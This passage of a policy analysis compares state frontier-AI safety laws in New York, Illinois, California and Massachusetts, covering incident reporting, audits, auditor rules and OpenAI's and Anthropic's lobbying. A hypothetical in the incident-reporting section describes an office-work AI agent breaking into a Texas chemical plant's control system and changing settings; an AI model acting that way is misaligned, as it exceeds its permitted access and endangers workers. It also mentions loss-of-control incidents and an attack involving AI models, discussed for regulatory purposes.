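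The most important changes weakened New York's law while making it match California's. Hochul and the sponsors removed the release ban, the general duty to have appropriate safeguards, the rule on repeatable test records and the officials' right to see a fuller copy of the safety protocol on request. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the attorney general lost the act's express power to seek a court order against a violation. The law no longer treats distilled models as a separate category, so it covers them only if they pass the ordinary computing threshold.

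New York also adopted California's four kinds of incident, while keeping its own 72-hour deadline for reporting them. The change in definition got less attention than the deadline, but it may matter more. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons, and nobody has yet been hurt. The June text would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Neither S 8828 nor SB 53 requires one until the theft leads to harm, by which time a report is much less useful for preventing an attack.

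The switch from computing costs to revenue is harder to classify, because it excludes some companies and adds others. The June text would have applied in full to a startup with $2 billion in venture capital and $50 million in annual revenue that spends $150 million on computing for one model. Under S 8828, that startup has only a frontier developer's basic duties, and the attorney general cannot fine it for neglecting them. But the June text did not cover a company with $3 billion in annual revenue that spends only $80 million to train a model above 10^26 operations, and S 8828 applies the full set of duties to it.

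City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the sponsors' test would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue, including some in China. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is probably right for established companies, but a new developer can train a powerful model before it has many customers. The change therefore made the laws match but somewhat narrowed New York's coverage.

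Two changes weakened New York's law without making it match California's. The maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, closer to California's limit but still three times as high. The effective date moved to January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53's. Under the June schedule, the two laws would have taken effect less than three months apart. The delay had practical reasons, since the state had to set up a new office and companies could first learn from complying with California's law. But it also gave large developers nine more months without a New York safety law.

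### What New York kept or added

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, and a reasonable belief that one has occurred is still enough to start it. City & State reports that Hochul's draft had used California's 15-day deadline and required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred.

The sponsors also changed the wording of the rule on safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company could perhaps describe its approach to protecting model weights with a paragraph on its principles. A detailed account of how it handles that protection should cover who can access the weights and what stops everyone else. Whether the wording matters will depend on how closely the state reads the frameworks.

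The most significant addition is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. S 8828 lets the office write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. These could require developers to provide more information after an incident, or copies of their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

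Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years or when something material changes, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. It must also publish a list of developers that have filed and, from 2028, an annual report on safety incidents.

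Some provisions that closely follow California's still differ in small ways. New York copied California's clause on equivalent federal reporting rules, but a developer that relies on it must also send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. New York would therefore keep receiving reports even if developers reported under a federal rule instead. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule for its internal risk summaries and notify the state, but in New York the office must agree to the schedule.

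New York's law is weaker than California's on whistleblowers because it has no section on them. This gap matters less because most major developers are in California, as MultiState notes. New York also exempts in-state universities doing academic research, and its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit may help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state laws that burden interstate trade.

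### Reporting one incident under both laws

A hypothetical case shows how these differences affect a company. A large frontier developer in California uses one of its models as an agent for office work and also offers the model to customers in New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers find records suggesting that over the weekend the model broke into the control system of a chemical plant in Texas and changed several settings. A leak at the plant on Sunday injured two workers, and the engineers don't yet know whether the changes caused it.

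If the model may still have access to the plant, another leak could happen at any moment. Both laws would then give the company 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, probably in Texas. The two statutes use almost the same wording, so one call should satisfy both.

The records and the timing of the leak are probably enough for a reasonable belief that the company lost control of the model and that someone was injured as a result. If so, its report to New York is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident, so the report there is due by March 16 if the count starts on Monday. If the company confirms the cause only on Friday, it could argue that it discovered the incident then and has until March 20 to report to California, but it would already have missed New York's deadline.

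Both states require the same information in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The company can write one report on Wednesday, send it to both states and amend it when the investigation is over, so complying with the second law adds little work. New York's 72-hour rule does add pressure to report before the facts are certain, but a national law with the same rule would too.

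If the company missed both deadlines, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the June text, New York could have fined it up to $10 million.

### Who wanted the changes

Hochul gave two reasons for rewriting the bill. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In a public statement, reported in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, she emphasized uniformity, saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. The two reasons call for different remedies, because a state can clarify a vague duty without copying another state's law.

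The same Axios article reports that technology lobbyists also negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that state bills should be uniform to give companies certainty. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the governor's proposal would remove key provisions that the industry opposed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

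The bill's supporters described the lobbying much more harshly. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores said lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. They did not break the figure down or say who had paid. In a December 12 letter published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025), New York parents accused some of the largest AI companies of an aggressive campaign and asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some said they had lost children to harms from chatbots and social media.

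These accounts are good evidence that companies wanted New York to adopt California's text and argued for it on grounds of uniformity, but weaker evidence that lobbying decided the outcome. Hochul may have agreed with the companies, and a governor who worries about driving away employers can reach the same position without being lobbied. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the 72-hour deadline and the new office went beyond the text they had favored.

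The sponsors had reason to describe the deal favorably, and both did. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the state had shown that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law can fairly be called the stronger of the first two frontier laws on deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but not on whistleblower protections.

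### Whether matching required the cuts

To match California's law, New York had to change some of its definitions. The two states could not have shared one test of who counts as a large developer if New York used computing costs and California used revenue. With two definitions of an incident, engineers would have had to check each event against two lists, often in a hurry. But New York could have adopted California's four kinds of incident and added the theft of model weights as a fifth. Developers would then have had to watch for one more event without learning new terms for the other four.

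Cutting the fines did not reduce companies' compliance work. A developer that obeys both laws pays no fine in either state, so it would not need extra staff or documents if one state's maximum were $10 million and the other's $1 million. A higher maximum may persuade a company to be more careful, but that is its purpose, and it would have the same effect if both states used it. Matching the laws also did not require New York's to take effect a year after California's.

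The release ban is the hardest case. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to release a model, so a company could have obeyed both laws by holding back a model that failed New York's test. It could have based the decision on the risk assessments it already had to summarize for California. The added compliance work would have been deciding, presumably with expensive lawyers, whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. A company that had to hold back a finished model could lose a great deal of revenue, but the loss would come from the ban itself rather than from differences between the two states' laws.

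Opponents of the ban could answer that its effects would have been much harder to confine to New York than those of a reporting deadline. A company can easily send one state an earlier report, but it can't easily withhold its main product from New York while selling it in New Jersey, so New York's judgment about acceptable risk might have become the country's. Hochul's point about specificity also has some force, because the June text did not define an unreasonable risk, and a court could later have disagreed with a developer that had made a careful decision. These are serious arguments against the ban, but they concern its reach and wording, and they would justify narrowing it or defining its terms even if California had the same provision.

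S 8828 still has a weak substitute for the ban. A large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and must comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, breaking that promise violates the law in both states. But the developer chooses whether to make the promise, and can revise it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

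The final agreement is evidence that a state can share another's definitions and still require more. New York's law has a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a separate disclosure statement. Even so, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* expects the amendments to ease some of the difficulty of complying in several states, and Cooley considers a harmonized compliance program feasible. Cooley warns, however, that rules from the new office could make the laws diverge again.

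The sponsors may have had little choice. If Hochul was prepared to veto the June bill, the alternative to S 8828 was no New York law, and by that standard they did well to get the deadline restored to 72 hours from 15 days. They were in a weak position partly because their bill predated SB 53 and differed from it almost everywhere, so the governor could propose replacing the whole text in the name of uniformity. When legislators start from the shared text and add a single duty, as Illinois's did in 2026 with independent audits, opponents have to argue against that duty on its merits.

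## Illinois adds independent audits to the shared text

Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, takes most of its wording from the California and New York laws. Its main addition is that a large frontier developer must pay an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. California and New York legislators had both considered such audits in 2025 and dropped them.

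### What Illinois copied

The Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines frontier models, large frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost exactly as the two earlier laws do. The ten topics of the safety framework and the contents of transparency reports are also nearly the same.

Where California and New York differ, the Illinois drafters usually chose the stricter version. They took New York's 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and disclosure statement, and California's protections for whistleblowers. But developers report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general rather than to a new office like New York's, and the drafters kept California's looser wording on what a framework must describe.

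*Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the right-leaning think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table shows where they differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York S 8828 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
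| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Federal rules that can replace the state's | Rules on incident reporting | Rules on incident reporting | Only rules that also cover catastrophic risk and audits |

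Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law, but New York's S 8828 contains no such requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York.

Apart from the audit, the third law adds little work. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send the same report to Illinois. The developer must also publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format and renew its disclosure statement more often. Illinois bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so a developer will not have to follow a separate Chicago rule.

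The last row of the table could matter if Congress acts. A federal rule on incident reports alone could satisfy California, but a developer that followed it would still have to report separately to Illinois, which accepts a federal rule only if it also requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The Illinois clause is awkwardly drafted, because it calls for the federal audits to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audits do not clearly cover.

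### How the audit works

The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A general accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, expects the four largest accounting firms to do most of the audits, according to ClawdBytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. Small research groups such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, could do others.

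The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the section on frameworks, but it also covers transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the section requires a company to follow its own framework, much of the auditor's work will be comparing the company's promises with its conduct. The deadlines for incident reports and the whistleblower rules are in other sections, so the audit does not have to cover them.

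At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a signed report on whether the company has substantially complied. The report describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority, and explains the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

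Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions for them as for the public, so the state has no automatic right to the full version. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably seek that copy in a lawsuit.

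A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A bad report does not itself lead to a fine, but it would give the attorney general a detailed account of any failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

The audit starts in 2028 partly because the Illinois duty to have a framework also starts then. According to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, legislators amended the bill to delay full implementation until 2028. The delay gives auditors time to learn work that few of them have done. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until 2029.

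### Why an audit is not a safety test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 60 on the company's own test. A model scores 55, and the company releases it. The auditor would check that staff ran the test before the release, recorded the score honestly and got approval from the right executive, but would not have to test the model. If staff took those steps, the company has complied, even if the test is too easy or a limit of 60 is reckless.

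*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". SB 315 doesn't require independent evaluation, in which outsiders test the model itself. A developer must say how it uses outside evaluators, but it can decide how much to use them.

The annual audit is still useful because it gives officials a regular source of information that does not depend on an employee taking a risk. Under SB 53, a developer already breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but California's attorney general would have to learn of the violation before acting on it, perhaps from a whistleblower or after an accident. Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to independent verification.

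Audits could also weaken the frameworks, because a company that expects an auditor to check every promise has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. New York's law limits this by requiring a detailed account of how the company handles each risk. If a developer publishes one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor will check it against the details that New York requires. The two laws, though different, are therefore stricter together than either is alone.

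### Why the duty passed in Illinois

The House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate by 52–5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Crowell & Moring also describe the House vote as unanimous and the Senate vote as nearly so. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to pay for audits, publicly supported the bill, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing.

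Illinois's audits start in 2028, and the audits dropped from California's SB 53 would have started in 2030, so the start date does not explain why Illinois succeeded where California failed. California's version was also not much harsher, since its auditors would have had a similar task and similar access to documents.

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any such standards exist for frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised the same problem in 2025, when they opposed AB 1405, a California bill to regulate AI auditors. In a letter the committee quotes, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who followed clear standards, kept company secrets and faced consequences for misconduct.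 The committee thought the lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle to audits in California, where legislators had put audit requirements into seven AI bills in about two years without enacting any.

The attitude of the largest developers is a better explanation. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that some form of outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that government, industry and academia should experiment with it first. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for giving government the power to block their release. The essay came out after Illinois legislators had voted, so it cannot have persuaded them. But a company ready to accept tests of its models had little reason to fight an audit of its paperwork. Support from the companies that would pay for the audits also made it harder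 for others to argue that they were unaffordable.

Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, gave another reason for companies to support it. He told WIRED that such laws make it "more likely for the federal government to pass something". A developer that wants one national rule may see another state law as a way to get it.

The timing also helped, because developers were already publishing frameworks for California and preparing to do so for New York, so most of what SB 315 required was work they had to do anyway. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who led the bill in the Senate, had introduced a bill of the same name in February. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) followed SB 53 closely and included plans for a public cloud computing system, which SB 315 leaves out. The Illinois governor had also said he intended to sign SB 315, whereas New York's sponsors had negotiated under the threat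 of a veto.

These causes are hard to separate with only one successful bill to study. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a Michigan bill also proposed third-party audits in 2025. If Michigan or another state adopts the same requirement without the developers' support, that support will look less important.

### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, two months after Pritzker signed SB 315, Governor Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one.

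AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

The independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. Auditors may not review systems or controls they designed for the company. They may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months, and the people doing an audit may not seek work with the company during the audit. The report must state the audit's limitations, including any important evidence the auditor could not see. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and members of the public can report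 misconduct to the state.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers a more specialized group of auditors. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. These organizations could therefore assess risk itself as well as compliance. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a recognized standard but need not treat it as decisive. Senator McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

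McNerney's bill was originally more ambitious. The version the Assembly committee considered in July would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every field that uses AI. The final law replaced the commission with the agency and working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

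TechNet opposed the July version with a form of the patchwork objection. It wrote that a state definition of what exceeds compliance "adds to a growing patchwork rather than reducing it", and pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. It warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of best practices. Legislators removed much of what TechNet had complained about when they dropped the two sets of standards. But states can still approve different auditors, and that part of the complaint remains reasonable.

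TechNet had also signed the letter saying that AI audits were premature because auditors had no standards. Its two positions are consistent if it wants standards from national or international bodies, as it said it did. But if states must wait for those bodies before writing rules for auditors, and must have those rules before requiring audits, companies could avoid audits for a long time.

### Using an Illinois audit in California

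California does not require frontier developers to be audited, so there is no California audit duty for an Illinois audit to satisfy. The important question is whether an auditor doing an Illinois audit would have to follow California's rules.

Most of the leading developers are in California, and an auditor checking a framework for Illinois would examine many of the same controls that the developer needs to comply with SB 53. From 2029, the audit could therefore be covered by AB 1405, even though the developer ordered it because of Illinois law. But "state law" in a California statute probably means California's law, and an auditor hired only to check compliance with Illinois's act could argue that it doesn't need to register.

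It is unclear whether AB 1405's exception for older audit laws covers Illinois audits. AB 1405 does not affect audits required by another statute that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". Illinois auditors would have a good argument if the relevant date is 2029, when the registration duty begins, but a weak one if it is January 1, 2027, because Illinois's act takes effect the same day and its audit duty begins a year later. California also may not have meant the exception to include other states' statutes. The agency could clear this up through regulations before 2029.

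In the meantime, a cautious developer can hire an auditor that plans to register. An auditor can meet both California's stricter independence rules and Illinois's ban on financial interests, and can write one report containing everything each state requires. The added burden would be a registration fee, some paperwork and perhaps a smaller choice of auditors.

SB 813 goes a little further toward recognition. It requires the agency, where practicable, to avoid duplication by accepting audits and assessments prepared for substantially similar requirements. But the clause applies to a section about choosing verification organizations, so for now an Illinois audit might do more to show an auditor's experience than to help the developer. The clause would be more useful if California later made audits compulsory and applied the same principle to them.

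Illinois requires a competent auditor but has no registry or designation process for identifying one. A developer could also use a California-designated auditor for the Illinois audit, since the designation would be good evidence of competence.

Neither state has fully dealt with auditors' dependence on the companies they check. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an attack that involved those models and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI provided the access for free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Illinois's act might treat such free access as ordinary payment, while California would ask whether it could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack,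 and rules about money cannot solve the technical problem of relying on a model to help investigate related models.

That investigation is also a rough guide to cost, though it was not a compliance audit and the figure leaves out staff time. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $400,000 would be 0.08% of annual revenue.

### A stricter standard or a new difference

Lawyers have described the Illinois law in opposite ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it an addition to an emerging patchwork, while DLA Piper sees the three states' laws as an emerging national standard for transparency. Both descriptions are defensible, because Illinois adds an audit duty to transparency duties that nearly match those of the other two states. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, considers the three laws an apparently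 intentional, coordinated set. The copied text proves that the Illinois drafters borrowed deliberately, but it doesn't prove that the three states agreed on a plan.

For now, the audit requirement adds to the cost of regulation but adds very little to the cost of complying with different state laws. A developer pays for one audit because one state requires it, and would pay about the same if Congress required it instead. If New York and California adopted the same requirement, one auditor could examine the company once and report to all three states. SB 315 does not prevent this, but it has no clause that accepts another state's audit in place of its own.

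States therefore seem more likely to end up with a common audit requirement than to stay split. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would also have required licensed organizations to verify large developers' compliance twice a year. MLex (2026) expects other states to pass laws like California's new ones in 2027.

The rules on who may be an auditor are more likely to diverge. If Ohio, Connecticut and California each approve auditors by different criteria, a developer might have to hire several firms to check the same documents. Large accounting firms could manage this fairly easily. California already lets licensed accountants, including those from other states whom it allows to practice there, meet most of AB 1405's rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. METR and similar research groups can't do this and would have to apply state by state, although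 they specialize in the models the audits concern.

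## OpenAI's campaign for matching laws and the Massachusetts dispute

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit requirement but disagreed over a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluation of the models themselves. The Massachusetts Senate passed the bill on July 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315. Anthropic endorsed the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI opposed it, preferring that states adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law.

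### From a federal shield to matching state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on advanced models. Technology companies then pressed Congress for nearly a year to block state AI laws, without success. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had a second plan, which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls reverse federalism. Under this plan, large states would pass closely matching laws that together work as a national standard, even if Congress does nothing. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, an interview from shortly before the Illinois vote, Lehane hoped that big states would "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard".

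Lehane thought that California, New York and Illinois would regulate in any case, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would choose. His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevent people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because the public has more confidence in the technology when government has a visible role.

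Lehane also told Politico that governors were "incredibly important", and that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through them. He said both governors worried that their states would lose part of the AI economy if their laws were too strict. Governor Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Lehane has reason to overstate OpenAI's influence, just as Newsom's office has reason to deny it, but Lehane's account fits what happened in New York, where the governor herself proposed replacing the RAISE Act with California's text.

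Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the same outlet that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, and had succeeded in weakening New York's law. He is an opponent with a personal grievance, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But OpenAI's approach in Illinois surprised him, because he had expected the company to push for a copy of the earlier laws without audits. He called its conduct before Illinois "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought its support for SB 315 looked more like a deliberate reset. If he is right, OpenAI adopted reverse federalism as a strategy only after the first two laws had converged.

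### Three shared elements and a warning about "policy creep"

OpenAI's fullest statement of what the states should share is Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, an essay dated July 15. It lists three elements:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments whose results the developer publishes;
- reporting of serious safety incidents;
- independent audits.

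Lehane accepts that legislators often add other provisions to win votes. But he warns that without discipline the states risk "policy creep" and a patchwork that would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety work. He is especially concerned about startups and small companies, though the heaviest duties in all three laws begin at $500 million in revenue.

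He also warns about "mission creep", arguing that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and can use classified systems. He would leave states free to experiment on other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity policy.

The list of three elements is evidence that a shared text can grow. While Illinois legislators were debating SB 315, its audit duty differed from other states' laws, but by mid-July OpenAI counted that duty among the essentials. Uniformity alone doesn't justify stopping at three, because evaluations would also become part of the shared text if enough states copied them from Massachusetts. OpenAI needs another reason to oppose evaluations, and the best one it offers is federal expertise.

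### A federal law built on the state texts

OpenAI sees matching state laws as a step toward a federal one. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes that Congress build on the requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The added requirements include a duty to evaluate models for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Auditors would follow common standards so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions.

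The blueprint also calls for two kinds of outside testing. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main body for testing advanced models, had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Private organizations certified by CAISI would also conduct periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds.

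OpenAI therefore accepts that the law should require developers to submit their models to outside tests. It disagrees with Massachusetts mostly about which government should require the tests and who should set the standards.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that Congress could preempt state laws at once, but the testing methods and certified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on don't exist yet and would take years to put in place. If preemption came first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system could work. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

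### Anthropic's support for stricter bills

Anthropic has supported each increase in what states require: the transparency rules of SB 53, the audits of SB 315 and now the evaluations in Massachusetts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reported in the spring that Anthropic was backing a competing bill in Illinois, although it too ended up publicly supporting SB 315.

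Anthropic's federal proposal is also stricter than OpenAI's. Its framework, published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, would let the government block releases, a power Amodei called for in his June essay. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the framework to aviation regulation. Until Congress acts, Anthropic wants states to go further than they have. It called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

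### What the Massachusetts bill would require

Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, had earlier proposed a stricter bill. According to a summary from the Massachusetts Legislature, it would have required the highest-risk models to have a kill switch that could shut down the whole system after a catastrophic misuse. The new provisions have no such requirement. They are part of a $575 million economic development package that senators approved, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

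The package originally contained only transparency rules like California's. Senator Rush's amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the strictest parts: public risk reports, annual audits and independent evaluations. These are now in Section 164 of the Senate's bill.

The text of Section 164 published by the Massachusetts Legislature covers the same companies as the other three laws. As in New York, a large developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The drafters kept California's ten topics and added one on the ability of a company's models to automate AI research and any extra risk that results.

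They also widened the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which none of the three existing laws requires. A loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk would also count, even without an injury. The reporting deadline is California's 15 days, which is longer than the one in New York and Illinois.

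A large developer would have to publish a risk report every 180 days. The report would cover the models the company has released and any models it uses internally that are more capable, and it would estimate how much catastrophic risk remains after the company's safeguards. It would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. None of the three existing laws requires a regular public report of this kind.

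The annual audit closely follows Illinois's. It leaves out the risk reports, which are the evaluators' job.

The evaluators would have three tasks:

- assess every type of catastrophic risk the company's models pose, considering the models' capabilities, the ways someone could cause harm with them and the company's safeguards;
- assess how well the models can automate AI research and whether this makes catastrophic risks greater or harder to control;
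- review the latest risk report, including its evidence, reasoning and redactions, and state whether they disagree with any of its claims.

The company must let evaluators use its most capable models, show them unredacted documents and answer their questions. It can protect its secrets with the same restrictions as in an Illinois audit. The evaluators themselves publish the public version of their findings within 30 days of delivering them, and it can be redacted on the same grounds as the company's own documents. The company may divide the work among several firms, such as one that specializes in biological weapons and another in cyberattacks.

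The developer in the earlier example has a model that scores 55 on the company's own biological weapons test, under the company's limit of 60. An Illinois auditor would check only that staff followed the company's rule. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to judge whether a model with that score can help someone make a weapon, and could publish a finding that the company's limit is too high. The findings would not give the state power to halt a release, so the company could still sell the model, but it would face pressure from publicity and perhaps from customers or investors.

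### How often the evaluations would happen

The bill requires a risk report at least every 180 days and an evaluation at least every 120 days, which is why accounts of it give both six months and four. *Economic Development Bill*, a summary by state senator Will Brownsberger, correctly gives four months for the evaluation.

The two intervals can require a company to pay for repeat evaluations of the same risk report. A company must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report. Suppose it publishes one on January 1, 2028, and evaluators do their work on January 31. The next evaluation is due by May 30, a month before the next risk report is due on June 29. That report requires another evaluation by July 29, and a fourth is due by November 26. The company would pay for four evaluations that year, two of them on reports that evaluators had already reviewed. If it published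 a new risk report every 120 days instead, it would need only three. A standing contract with one evaluator might also satisfy the 30-day rule, but the text is unclear.

The Massachusetts attorney general could seek the same maximum fines as in New York and Illinois, but might not be able to fine a company for failing to hire an evaluator. The penalty clause lists failures to publish or transmit required documents, report incidents, make honest statements or follow the company's own framework, but not failure to hire an evaluator. A company that never hired one would have no evaluation report to link to, and could argue that it had not failed to publish anything. Illinois's law allows a fine for skipping the audit, and Massachusetts legislators could fix the omission by adding one clause.

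### The case against the evaluations

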